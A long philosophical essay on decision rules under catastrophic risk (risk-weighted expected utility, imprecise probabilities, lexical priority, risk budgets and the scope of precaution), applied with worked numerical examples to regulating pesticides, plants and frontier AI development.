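Buchak imagines someone choosing a career. Law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. The expected values are 0.99 and 1, so expected value favors music. Buchak thinks this leaves out how much the person cares about making sure that things don't go badly, compared with having a chance that they go extremely well. A person has only one life, and she sees no argument that everyone must strike this balance the same way.

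Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. In expected value, the weight is the probability of getting at least that improvement. A risk-avoidant person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the probability. Law school is then worth 0.99² × 1 ≈ 0.98, and music school only 0.1² × 10 = 0.1.

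In the main example, the worst outcome is −10,000, and there is a 99.5% chance of an improvement of 10,100. With squared weights the activity is worth

−10,000 + 0.995² × 10,100 ≈ −0.75.

This is just below 0, so the theory favors the precaution. The break-even probability falls from 0.99% to about 0.50%, because squaring roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of catastrophe.

For this one choice, the same verdict follows from expected value if the catastrophe counts as about −20,000 instead of −10,000. But no revaluation of the outcomes can reproduce all the choices that the theory allows. The classic illustration comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) presents it as a lottery with 100 tickets.

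| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A but C to D. The first 89 tickets pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. So anyone who maximizes expected value and prefers B to A must also prefer D to C, whatever the money is worth to them. With squared weights, however, someone can consistently prefer B to A and C to D. For example, if the three prizes are worth 0, 1 and 2, then A is worth 0.9901 and B is worth 1, while C is worth 0.02 and D is worth 0.0121.

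Buchak therefore rejects the assumption that people should disregard whatever two options have in common. Some defenders of expected value say that the puzzle disappears once the regret of losing a guaranteed million counts as part of the outcome. Buchak's theory allows the trade-offs that the lexical model rules out. If the activity yielded 101 instead of 100, it would be worth about 0.24 at a 0.5% risk, and a risk-avoidant person would go ahead. Buchak also maintains that her theory satisfies the conditions in Peterson's proofs, provided that shifting probability from a bad outcome to a good one always counts as an improvement.

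The precaution also doesn't have to sacrifice little or be certain to work, as it did under Gardiner's restricted maximin. In Buchak's simplified climate example, unrestricted industry yields 500 for future people with a 95% chance and −10,000 with a 5% chance. Limiting emissions yields 0 with a 99% chance and −10,000 with a 1% chance. The expected values are −25 and −100, which favors industry. Squared weights give about −524 and −199, which favors the limits even though they give up a likely gain of 500 and might fail.

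### Where the theories disagree

The two approaches depart from expected value in different places.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value | Two-step rule | Buchak's theory, squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3% | Activity | Activity | Activity |
| Exactly 0.5% | Activity | Activity | Precaution |
| Exactly 2% | Precaution | Precaution | Precaution |
| Between 0.6% and 0.9% | Activity | Activity | Precaution |
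| Between 0.1% and 5% | No single verdict | Precaution | No single verdict |

In this example, the two-step rule adds something only when the range includes probabilities on both sides of 0.99%. If every model is on the same side, the rule is redundant, however much the models disagree. Buchak's theory with squared weights requires a probability, and it gives a different answer from expected value only when that probability is between 0.50% and 0.99%. If the weights equal the probabilities, following the theory is the same as maximizing expected value.

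Buchak shows how to combine the two ideas: calculate each option's risk-weighted value at every probability in the range, then compare the options' lowest values. The combined rule can be more cautious than either idea alone. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 0.6%. The two-step rule selects the activity, since it has the higher expected value throughout the range. But with squared weights the activity is worth about −21 at 0.6%, so the combined rule selects the precaution.

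The two attitudes can also favour opposite choices. Buchak compares a programme that is nearly certain to do 1 unit of good with one that has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would do 100 units of harm. Their expected values are about equal. A risk-avoidant donor prefers the second programme, because it improves the worst scenarios. But suppose the second programme's chance of success is known only to lie between 0.5% and 1.5%. Its lowest expected value is then 0.5, compared with about 1 for the first programme, so the two-step rule rejects the programme that might prevent the disaster.

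This seriously limits any attempt to base precaution on imprecise probabilities. The rule favors caution when people know least about the danger, but favors leaving the danger alone when they know least about the remedy. According to Stewart, Buchak argues elsewhere that precautionary reasoning should rest on risk avoidance rather than on aversion to imprecise probabilities.

### Who sets the range and the weights?

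If the highest credible estimate is 0.9%, the activity's lowest expected value is 9.1 and the two-step rule selects it. If one more model puts the chance at 1%, the lowest value is −1 and the rule selects the precaution. An opponent of the activity therefore needs only one pessimistic model that others will accept as credible. An optimistic model does not help the activity's supporters, because the second step does not use the low end of the range.

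This resembles the contrary expert in Stefánsson's epidemic, but the problem is less severe. In the lexical model, no economic gain could outweigh the expert's prediction, whereas here raising the activity's yield from 100 to 102 would reverse the verdict. People can also soften the second step by giving some weight to the highest expected value as well as the lowest, a rule known as alpha-maximin. With a probability range of 0.1% to 1.5%, the activity is worth −51.5 at worst and 89.9 at best. Giving the best figure a quarter of the weight makes the activity worth about −16, and giving it half makes it worth 19.2, so the choice of weight needs its own defense.

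Even a softened rule doesn't settle which models belong in the range. The two-step rule takes the admissible probabilities as given, so whoever chooses the models must still decide how much evidence a threat needs. Sprenger, in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, opposes purely decision-theoretic versions of the precautionary principle and argues that precaution should also cover how scientists construct, evaluate and use their models. For instance, an agency could fix its standards for a credible model before anyone knows which policy those standards will favor. That would prevent some manipulation, though people would still disagree about the standards.

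Buchak's theory needs someone to choose the weights, and squaring is only one option. She speculates that counting the worse half of an option's outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Squaring counts the worse half three times as much. Raising each probability to the power of about 2.6 instead would reach her limit and put the break-even probability at about 0.38%. So with weightings of this form, the most cautious attitude she would clearly allow lowers the break-even point by a factor of about 2.6, while the models in the example differ by a factor of 50. Where experts disagree that much, the choice of range will usually matter more than the choice of weights.

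### Can better evidence lead to a worse choice?

When people maximize expected value, free evidence never makes their choices worse on average, because they can always ignore it. Neither of the other theories guarantees this.

Suppose that 10,000 pesticides each have the payoffs in the example and that exactly 50 of them are catastrophic, though nobody knows which. Any one pesticide has a 0.5% chance of being catastrophic, so a regulator following the two-step rule approves it. Half of the pesticides carry a chemical marker, but nobody knows whether the dangerous ones tend to carry it. The chance that a marked pesticide is catastrophic could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the 50 carry the marker, to 50/5,000, or 1%, if all of them do. A regulator who tests a pesticide and finds the marker refuses it, because the upper end of this range is just above the break-even point. The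 range is the same if the marker is absent, so the regulator refuses every pesticide after the test, whatever the result, but would approve every one without it.

A trader could profit from this. Before seeing the test result, someone who follows the rule would pay 10 for the right to use the pesticide, since using it has an expected value of 49.5. After the test, the lowest expected value of using it is −1 and not using it is worth 0, so they would sell the right back for 0.5. They would then be 9.5 poorer and no longer have the right.

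Risk-weighting leads to similar trouble, even with precise probabilities. Suppose someone who prefers gamble B in the lottery, with its certain million, may choose between A and B after hearing whether their ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, they get a million either way. If it isn't, they must choose between a certain million, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of five million, worth about 1.65 with squared weights. They will take the chance, and so in effect choose gamble A, which they considered worse than B. By their own standards, they would have been better off without the news, and they would pay a little not to hear it.

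One reply is that people should judge whole plans, as Buchak says we should, rather than each choice in isolation, and then keep to them. The plan of approving every pesticide has an expected value of 49.5 per pesticide wherever the marker occurs, so the two-step rule favors that plan, and a regulator who kept to it would lose nothing to the trader. However, this regulator would have to approve a marked pesticide that the rule would refuse if it came up by itself. An agency bound by published policy could do that more easily than a person.

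Another reply is that people can foresee what they will do and avoid the trap, either by refusing the trader's first offer or by declining to look at the marker. That protects them from the trader, but a regulator who avoids evidence about pesticides would be hard to defend in public.

A defender may also accept the result. If it is reasonable to be more cautious when less is known about a particular case, then learning that a pesticide has a marker of unknown significance does put the regulator in a harder position. That difficulty would come from ignorance, and no rule could remove it. This is a fair point about the regulator's situation, but it doesn't explain why the regulator should refuse all 10,000 pesticides when approving them all is clearly better on average. E-admissibility without the second step is less vulnerable, because it would still permit approval after the test. Stewart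 doesn't try to settle the dispute, but he notes that Teddy Seidenfeld and Matthias Troffaes prefer E-admissibility to Gamma-maximin, and that Marciano Siniscalchi and Brian Hill have answered some critics of aversion to imprecise probabilities.

### Whose attitude to risk should count in public decisions?

Even if people may weigh risks differently in their own lives, an official who decides for millions of others needs a reason to use one weighting rather than another. Buchak proposes the Risk Principle, under which someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude, so that nobody can reasonably complain that the choice was too risky. Since nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, she concludes that climate policy should be very cautious.

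Her example is a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts in a shared car don't work. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive them without repairing the belts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why the default should favor caution. The example may also depend on the delay doing little harm. If a passenger were on the way to hospital for urgent treatment, the driver could hardly assume that no one could reasonably object to repairing the belts first.

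Mogensen accepts the ideal of respecting other people's attitudes but argues that it doesn't support Buchak's conclusion. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the usual preferences about the lottery. One policy gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, and the other gives Afryea A and Beom-seok D. Both people prefer the first policy. Yet whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same two amounts, sometimes to different people. An official who cares only about total welfare should therefore be indifferent between the policies, while one who respects the two people's attitudes should choose the first.

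Mogensen infers that respecting people's attitudes to risk means weighing the risks to each person separately and then combining the results, rather than applying a cautious weighting to society's total. But the separate calculation requires each person to have some level of welfare in every possible outcome, so it makes no sense for the many future people who would exist in only some outcomes. The argument therefore fails for decisions about the long-run future, where Buchak's principle was supposed to demand the most caution.

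In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh go further and deny that people need to take others' attitudes to risk into account at all. They also appeal to the non-identity problem. Large policies change who is born, so someone who would never have existed under a safer policy can't easily complain that the riskier one wronged them.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used a principle like Buchak's to argue that total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of welfare, favors hastening human extinction once it includes aversion to risk (restated in *Utilitarianism and risk*, 2023). Most supporters of precaution would reject this conclusion. The main example shows how it could follow if the activity is humanity's survival. Survival then has a 99.5% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 0.5% chance of leading to one so full of suffering that it is worth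 −10,000, while extinction is worth 0. Expected value favors survival, but squared weights favor extinction. If the chance of the terrible future were known only to lie between 0.1% and 5%, the two-step rule would favor extinction too.

Mogensen reports that Pettigrew takes this as a reason to doubt the method, which he associates with longtermists, of combining a theory of value with a decision rule and accepting whatever follows. This also shows that neither theory determines which policy is precautionary. That depends on which outcomes people consider worst, and someone who ranks extinction below every other future will reach the opposite conclusion with the same formula.

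Instead of appealing to individuals' attitudes, a defender can hold that public decisions call for some fixed attitude to risk. Buchak lists this as one possibility, alongside using the decision maker's own attitude or the attitudes of the people affected. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) connected taking risks for another person with sharing benefits and burdens among several people, and described more than one way of completing the resulting principle. A fixed public attitude would avoid Mogensen's problem with people who may never exist, since it would apply to society's total. But the official would then have to justify squaring the probabilities, or any other weighting, on ethical grounds, and the weighting used in expected value would be one of the candidates.

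## Does the verdict change when a series of acts is judged as one?

An official who has settled on an attitude to risk still has to decide which acts to judge together. Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and below that limit weighs costs and benefits in the ordinary way. Twenty companies apply, one after another, to build plants that each carry an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Each plant is well below the limit, so the regulator approves all twenty if they are useful enough. But the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

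1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 1.98%,

almost twice the limit. If a single company had applied to build all twenty, the regulator would have refused.

Stefánsson's two chemicals, each acceptable alone but not together, raised the same difficulty. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* he concludes that, in practice, a planner has to consider at once every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, rather than considering each one when a farmer applies to use it. He later wrote that nobody can safely apply the rule without foreseeing all future decisions and recalling all past ones.

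The same problem can arise with precautions. Suppose twenty safety measures would each lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the regulator ignores differences smaller than one point. No single measure then seems worth requiring, though together they would lower the chance by two points.

The choice of scope also brings back the dilemma. If regulators judge acts one at a time, few acts will reach the limit and the principle will rarely require anything. If they judge everything people will ever do as a single series, almost every course, including giving up a technology, carries more than a 1% chance of catastrophe and is therefore forbidden. A useful principle needs a scope between these two, which the usual wordings don't supply.

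### Precaution over time

Risks that are likely and harmful enough to meet a precautionary principle's conditions typically build up over time. In *Time for Caution* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the principle can therefore prevent delay only if it constrains a series of choices, which requires more structure than the usual wordings have.

She also argues that a principle of this kind itself invites delay, partly because the threshold is usually vague. In the example, ten plants carry a total risk of just under 1%, and the eleventh raises it to 1.09%. A regulator with a sharp limit and good records would stop at ten. If the limit is only "about 1%", no single plant seems to push the risk over it, and the regulator can always promise to stop after the next one.

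Thoma's other reason is that people tend to ignore risks that have already passed. Suppose the acts are brief experiments that either cause a catastrophe immediately or leave no danger behind. After ten safe experiments, the chance that the next ten will cause a catastrophe is again just under 1%, so a regulator who looks only ahead approves them. Ten at a time, the regulator could approve a hundred experiments, which at the outset had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

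Yet the regulator has good reason to ignore the first ten experiments, because they can no longer hurt anyone and the eleventh is exactly as dangerous as the first. A defender can reply, as with the 10,000 pesticides, that the regulator should judge the whole plan at the start and keep to it, but this reply has the same drawback in both cases.

The difficulty is smaller when the danger persists. If the first ten plants are still running, they may still cause a catastrophe, so even a regulator who considers only future risks has to count them.

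### Does expected value have the same problem?

Suppose each plant yields 1 if all goes well and −500 if it leads to catastrophe. Its expected value is 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499. If the plants are independent and their gains and losses add up, the expected value of the series is the sum of the plants' expected values.

| Plants judged together | Chance of at least one catastrophe | 1% limit | Expected value |
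|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | Allows | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.996% | Allows | 5.0 |
| 11 | 1.09% | Forbids | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.98% | Forbids | 10.0 |

If a catastrophe counted as −2,000 instead, one plant would have an expected value of about −1 and twenty would have about −20. A regulator who maximizes expected value would then reject both the single plant and the series. In either case, the verdict does not depend on how many plants the regulator judges together.

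Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that the trouble affects any theory on which some reasons outweigh every amount of an ordinary good. Such a theory needs a rule for cases where there is only a chance that the overriding reason applies. If it forbids any chance at all, it has the lexical model's trouble with the particle collider. If it applies only when people are certain, it almost never applies. If it sets a threshold, it may permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Huemer avoids these problems by giving every reason a finite weight and multiplying that by the probability that the reason applies, which is close to following expected value.

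Stefánsson points out, however, that many other choice rules can also give conflicting advice about single acts and series, especially where trivial harms add up to a serious one. Even expected value can go wrong in such cases if people apply it carelessly. Suppose the plants all strain the same river, so that n of them carry an n² × 0.005% chance of catastrophe. One plant carries a 0.005% chance and twenty carry 2%. Each plant yields 1 whatever happens, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. A regulator who treats each plant as the only one compares a gain of 1 with an expected loss of 0.05, and approves all twenty. The expected loss from all twenty is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which cancels the total gain of 20.

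A regulator who counted the plants already running would stop at ten, because the eleventh would yield 1 but add 0.105 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 1.05. Ten plants yield 10 at an expected loss of 5. So a regulator who uses expected value also needs to know about other decisions when one act makes another more dangerous. A regulator who uses a threshold needs to know about them even when the acts are independent, and defenders of precautionary rules with thresholds have to justify this extra requirement.

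### One more AI system

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, applies Thoma's argument to AI. She is commenting on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about how humanity might survive powerful AI, for example by banning it. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians who reflect on the precautionary principle will see the need for a ban. A single new system adds very little to the risk of extinction and may bring large benefits, for example in medicine or public services, so a decision maker who considers only that system will favor deploying it. If the decision maker instead considers all decisions to develop and deploy advanced AI together, they may find the total risk high enough to call for caution.

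Decision makers also cannot settle the matter by doing whatever is recommended under both scopes, because the recommendations differ. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose a narrow scope because they have been so short-sighted about climate change.

She goes further and suggests that, at the narrow scope, the principle would probably require deployment. Most versions don't support this. A rule whose conditions aren't met requires nothing and forbids nothing, so the case for deployment then comes from the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Her main point still holds, because a principle that doesn't apply gives politicians no reason for a ban.

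### Decisive and accumulative risk

Vredenburgh relies on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a harmful goal. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

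Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind of risk with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these alone would end civilization. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

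Vredenburgh's model of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash as governments deregulated them over several decades. A bank that ran short could still borrow from others, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead people to ban AI. Vredenburgh doubts that an accident would do so in time, because a system that is slowly losing its resilience, as the banking system was, may produce no serious accident until it is too late.

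Accumulative risks raise the scope problem more clearly, but Vredenburgh thinks decisive risks can raise it too. If each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the chance of extinction, the total may be large even though each addition is small.

The distinction affects how much the problem counts against precaution. If the decisive risks of different systems are independent, an expected-value rule can handle them one at a time, but a threshold can't. Accumulative risks are like the plants on the river. The harm one system does depends on how many others are in use, so anyone who assesses the systems separately will underestimate the danger, whichever rule they follow. The European Environment Agency wrote that regulators' appraisals had traditionally dealt inadequately with cumulative effects.

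### A risk budget

The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the whole series. With a 1% limit on the total risk from all twenty independent plants, the regulator can approve ten, but it needs a way to choose them. If every applicant gets an equal share of the limit, each plant may carry only a 0.05% risk and none qualifies. If the regulator approves plants in the order of application, it may approve ten useless ones and then have to reject ten valuable ones.

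Suppose the plants' gains range from 1 to 20 in steps of 1. The regulator does the most good within the budget by approving the plants with gains from 11 to 20. Maximizing expected value leads to the same choice if a catastrophe counts as a loss of between 10,000 and 11,000, because a 0.1% chance of it is then an expected loss of between 10 and 11. A well-run budget thus has the same effect as counting each unit of risk as a fixed loss.

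The risk budget and expected value give different verdicts when circumstances change. Suppose twenty more plants become possible, each with a gain of 30 and the same risk. The budget still allows only ten plants, all of them from the new group. Expected value, with the same weight on risk as before, approves all twenty new plants and the best ten old ones. The budget is therefore substantive, but a defender has to explain why the total risk should stay at 1% however much people would gain by exceeding it.

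Huemer raises a different objection, using the example of courts that may not exceed some limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person. If the limit is 1%, the courts might convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.001%. A million convictions just below that level would still include about ten innocent people, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%. Applying the limit to the whole series would therefore rule out almost any system of criminal justice.

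This objection is weaker against a budget for extinction. A society can accept a few wrongful convictions in order to have courts, but extinction happens only once, and everyone faces the total chance of it. Even so, a budget with no end date is very demanding. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would exceed 1% in the eleventh year and reach 63% after a thousand years, so people would have to keep reducing the yearly risk towards zero.

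Huemer also asks whose acts count. If a jury has to count the risks that other juries took, it must demand more proof as the number of trials grows. If each jury counts only its own risks, one might need to be 95% sure of guilt and another 99% sure, because of cases unrelated to the defendant. A risk budget for AI would raise similar questions. If every company had its own budget, a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. If all companies shared one budget, the first to release a system would leave less of it for the others.

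Huemer also considers limiting the risk to each person instead. Courts could then still punish people, since any one defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful punishment. But if the limit were 10%, a soldier would be allowed to end a war by destroying one of ten cities at random, which exposes each resident to exactly a 10% risk, but not by shooting one man with a 10.1% chance of being innocent. For a global catastrophe, the change makes no difference, because everyone bears the risk from every system.

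Stefánsson also mentions letting the threshold vary so that the verdicts on single acts and on series always agree. He doubts that such a rule would be coherent, or useful in practice, without being ad hoc.

### What could justify a scope?

Lawmakers could fix the scope in advance, for instance by limiting the total risk a regulator can approve each year to 1%. That would stop regulators from choosing whichever scope gave the answer they wanted. But it would allow ten plants in December and ten more in January, and over a decade the total risk could reach 9.6%. Lawmakers would still have to justify using a year as the period.

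*Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* models a decision maker who doesn't know whether past actions have passed a tipping point and who has trouble keeping to the best plan over time. In this model, imposing a restriction at the start of a period is optimal when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because the decision maker would otherwise expand activity too quickly. This is a good argument for binding oneself, but it depends on a weakness in how people carry out plans and doesn't show that catastrophe deserves more weight than expected value gives it.

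The scope could instead depend on what the decision maker controls. A company deciding whether to release a model can't decide for the whole industry, while a government writing licensing rules chooses a policy for many models at once. The company may then reasonably judge one release and the government the whole series. Their verdicts can differ without contradiction because they are choosing between different options. But no government controls what other countries or its own successors will do, so how wide a scope it should adopt depends partly on how much cooperation it can expect, which the precautionary principle doesn't determine.

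For accumulative risks, regulators might avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the fragility of the whole system instead of adding up thousands of tiny contributions to the danger. Vredenburgh points to the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could still meet their capital and liquidity requirements after a sudden shock. A comparable test for AI might measure whether hospitals and payment systems would keep working if a widely used model failed. Vredenburgh says researchers still have to develop such methods. Regulators also couldn't work out from a bad result which of the many systems to restrict.

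## Do the surviving versions say anything about frontier AI that expected value does not?

Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge AI systems one at a time. Suppose a government instead decides about the whole future of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. It can let development continue, delay it for some years while safety research catches up, or stop it permanently. Without a catastrophe, advanced AI is worth 100 if it arrives soon and 80 if it arrives later, and never having it is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −10,000. These values are illustrative, as are the probabilities in the three cases below.

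| | Continue | Delay | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value without a catastrophe | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Case 1: chance of catastrophe | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Case 1: expected value | −910 | −626 | −200 |
| Case 2: chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Case 2: expected value | 89.9 | 71.9 | −5 |
| Case 3: chance of catastrophe | 0.1% to 5% | 0.1% to 4% | 0.1% to 8% |
| Case 3: lowest expected value | −405 | −323 | −800 |

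In Case 1, for example, continuing has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −910. Even stopping leaves some risk. In Cases 1 and 2, that risk comes from dangers that stopping doesn't cause, such as natural pandemics. In Case 3, stopping may also create dangers, for instance by driving research into secret military programmes, and the plausible models differ on all three options.

### What each rule selects

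| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Stop | Continue | No single verdict |
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Steel's principle, plausible mechanism | Stop | Stop | No verdict |
| Lexical model | Stop | Stop | No single verdict |
| Stewart's two-step rule | Stop | Continue | Delay |
| Buchak's theory, squared weights | Stop | Continue | No single verdict |

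In Case 1, nobody needs a precautionary principle, because expected value already favors stopping and every rule that gives a verdict agrees.

Gardiner's rule never applies here, because it requires a precaution that is certain to avoid catastrophe and requires people to give up little they care about. Even stopping leaves some risk. If stopping were perfectly safe, people would still have to give up 100, which they presumably care about.

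Suppose we use a version of Steel's principle that restricts any activity that might lead to catastrophe through a plausible mechanism. Continuing and delaying both fail, because both end with advanced AI. Stopping passes in Cases 1 and 2, where it causes no new danger, so the principle's verdict differs from that of expected value in Case 2. In Case 3 stopping might itself lead to catastrophe, so it fails too, and the principle leaves no option to recommend.

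The lexical model also selects stopping in Case 2, because 0.05% is the smallest of the three risks. In Case 3 the result depends on the risk estimates. On the lowest estimates all three options are equally risky, so the model selects continuing for its benefits, but on the highest estimates it selects delay.

Only Stewart's rule gives a definite verdict in Case 3. If any combination of the estimates is possible, each option has the highest expected value under at least one combination, so all three pass the first step. The rule then selects delay, because its lowest expected value is the highest of the three.

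Squared weights don't change the verdict in the first two cases, but they can when the risks fall between those two. If the chances of catastrophe were 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.1%, the three options would have expected values of 19.2, 9.4 and −10, which favors continuing. With squared weights, they would be worth about −61.0, −60.6 and −20, which favors stopping.

### How firm are the disagreements?

The disagreement in Case 2 depends on how bad a catastrophe is. Expected value would favor delay if a catastrophe were worse than about −100,000, and stopping, as the lexical model does, if it were worse than about −266,000. Someone who thinks extinction would also destroy the value of a very long future could easily accept such figures. The lexical model would then add nothing in this case, although it would still select stopping if the benefits of AI were a thousand times larger.

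Expected value is just as sensitive in Case 1. If a catastrophe counted as only −1,000, delay would have the highest expected value, at 4.4, compared with −10 for continuing and −20 for stopping.

In Case 3, people who had to settle on a guess might reach Stewart's verdict by expected value alone. Suppose they consider two models, one with the lowest estimate for each option and one with the highest. Delay has the highest expected value if they give the pessimistic model more than about a fifth of the weight. Stewart's rule adds something for people who can't justify any particular weighting, or who would give the pessimistic model less weight than that.

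The rule's result also depends on the highest estimates of risk. If one credible model put the risk from delay at 5% instead of 4%, the lowest value for delay would fall to −424 and the rule would select continuing. If the highest estimate for stopping were 3% instead of 8%, the rule would select stopping. People who disagree about the side effects of a ban can therefore apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions.

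### Which case is closest to reality?

The choice depends on how much each option changes the risk. Given the values above, delaying is better than continuing if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Stopping is better than delaying if it lowers the chance by at least about another 0.8 points.

Most published estimates concern only the danger of building advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain and call for a global ban. MacAskill instead puts the risk of an AI takeover at "e.g. 1%-40%" (quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) and favors many measures that would each help a little.

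An older survey shows a similar lack of agreement. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, report that over a third of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of extinction claim only that the risk is unclear and so can't be dismissed, not that extinction is likely.

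Sunstein doubts that anyone can narrow down the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. He asks whether it is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis anybody could answer.

These figures are all far above the 0.1% in Case 2, where the lexical model and Steel's principle disagree most clearly with expected value. If delay would remove a tenth of the risk, then on the illustrative values its expected value would be higher than that of continuing whenever the risk of continuing was above about 2%. Nearly all of MacAskill's range is above that, so if delay worked that well, expected value would already favor it for most people in this debate.

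Whether it would work is much less clear. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025. The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions among the least promising measures. They were more hopeful about voluntary standards and rewards for people who find and disclose risks. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. The panel was small and answered before the security incidents of 2026, but its doubts apply to any calculation that assumes an effective delay.

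The real choice therefore most resembles Case 3. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of 40 even within MacAskill's range, and people also dispute how much a delay would help and how dangerous a ban would be. Stewart's rule could matter here, but only after somebody decides which estimates are credible.

### Sunstein on eliminating the worst case

Sunstein accepts that AI may be a case where nobody can assign probabilities, but he sees three problems with using maximin there. Eliminating the worst case might impose heavy burdens and risks, sacrifice large benefits or even "miracles", or create new dangers of unknown probability. The third problem is why stopping does so badly in Case 3.

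Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Neither question requires probabilities. Suppose that allowing a technology would produce annual net benefits of $2 billion at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it. But if society could easily bear a loss of $10 million, Sunstein thinks regulators might reasonably allow the technology for the possible $2 billion gain.

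Known limits on costs and benefits can also settle the matter, as in his example of the $100 million regulation. The same would be true if certain uses of AI would cost $500 million and bring benefits of at least $600 million. This reasoning doesn't help if the costs might range from zero to human extinction and the benefits from zero to trillions of dollars, which is closer to the dispute about frontier AI.

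Sunstein also warns against applying maximin to many dangers at once. A society might face ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability and ten lesser disasters that are each 90% likely. If it spent whatever was necessary to prevent the first catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the lesser disasters.

He offers no rule for the hardest cases. Where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI. He adds, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." This is a surprising precautionary judgment from the principle's best-known critic, but it doesn't settle whether a government should delay or stop.

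### Circular A-4 and the case for numbers

American agencies have long had official guidance on such choices. Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in 2003, explains how to analyze the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. The Biden administration revised it in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the Office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

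According to Sunstein, the 2003 text suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but warns that delay also has costs. Deferring an AI regulation lets development continue in the meantime, so it is the opposite of delaying the technology.

Between the two versions, Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed an amendment on catastrophic and existential risks that would require agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of relevant policies. He rejected the precautionary principle as an alternative because he found it theoretically unjustified, "practically indeterminate" and, since cost-benefit analysis is so well established, politically unrealistic.

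Phillips-Robins mainly argues that deep uncertainty is not a coherent idea in practical policymaking. People may decline to put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway, but if they ride it, they are treating the chance as negligible. They can refuse a bet, but at a crosswalk they have to either cross or wait. Governments also have to choose, so he thinks they should make their probabilities explicit.

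Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and this doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds. His reply successfully answers the claim that deep uncertainty doesn't exist. A government that chooses delay in Case 3 acts as if it gave the pessimistic model at least a fifth of the weight, but it may have no evidence for that weight.

Phillips-Robins has a stronger case when he calls the precautionary principle indeterminate, since only one of the five rules yields a definite verdict in Case 3. Expected value doesn't yield one either until someone chooses the weights, but if an agency has to publish its weights, other people can at least criticize them.

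He also thinks policymakers should be wary of calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, so he would require a written justification alongside the figures. Under his proposed principles, agencies should not ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. This deals with remote dangers without the sharp cut-off that the lexical model needs, though it leaves more to the agency's judgment.

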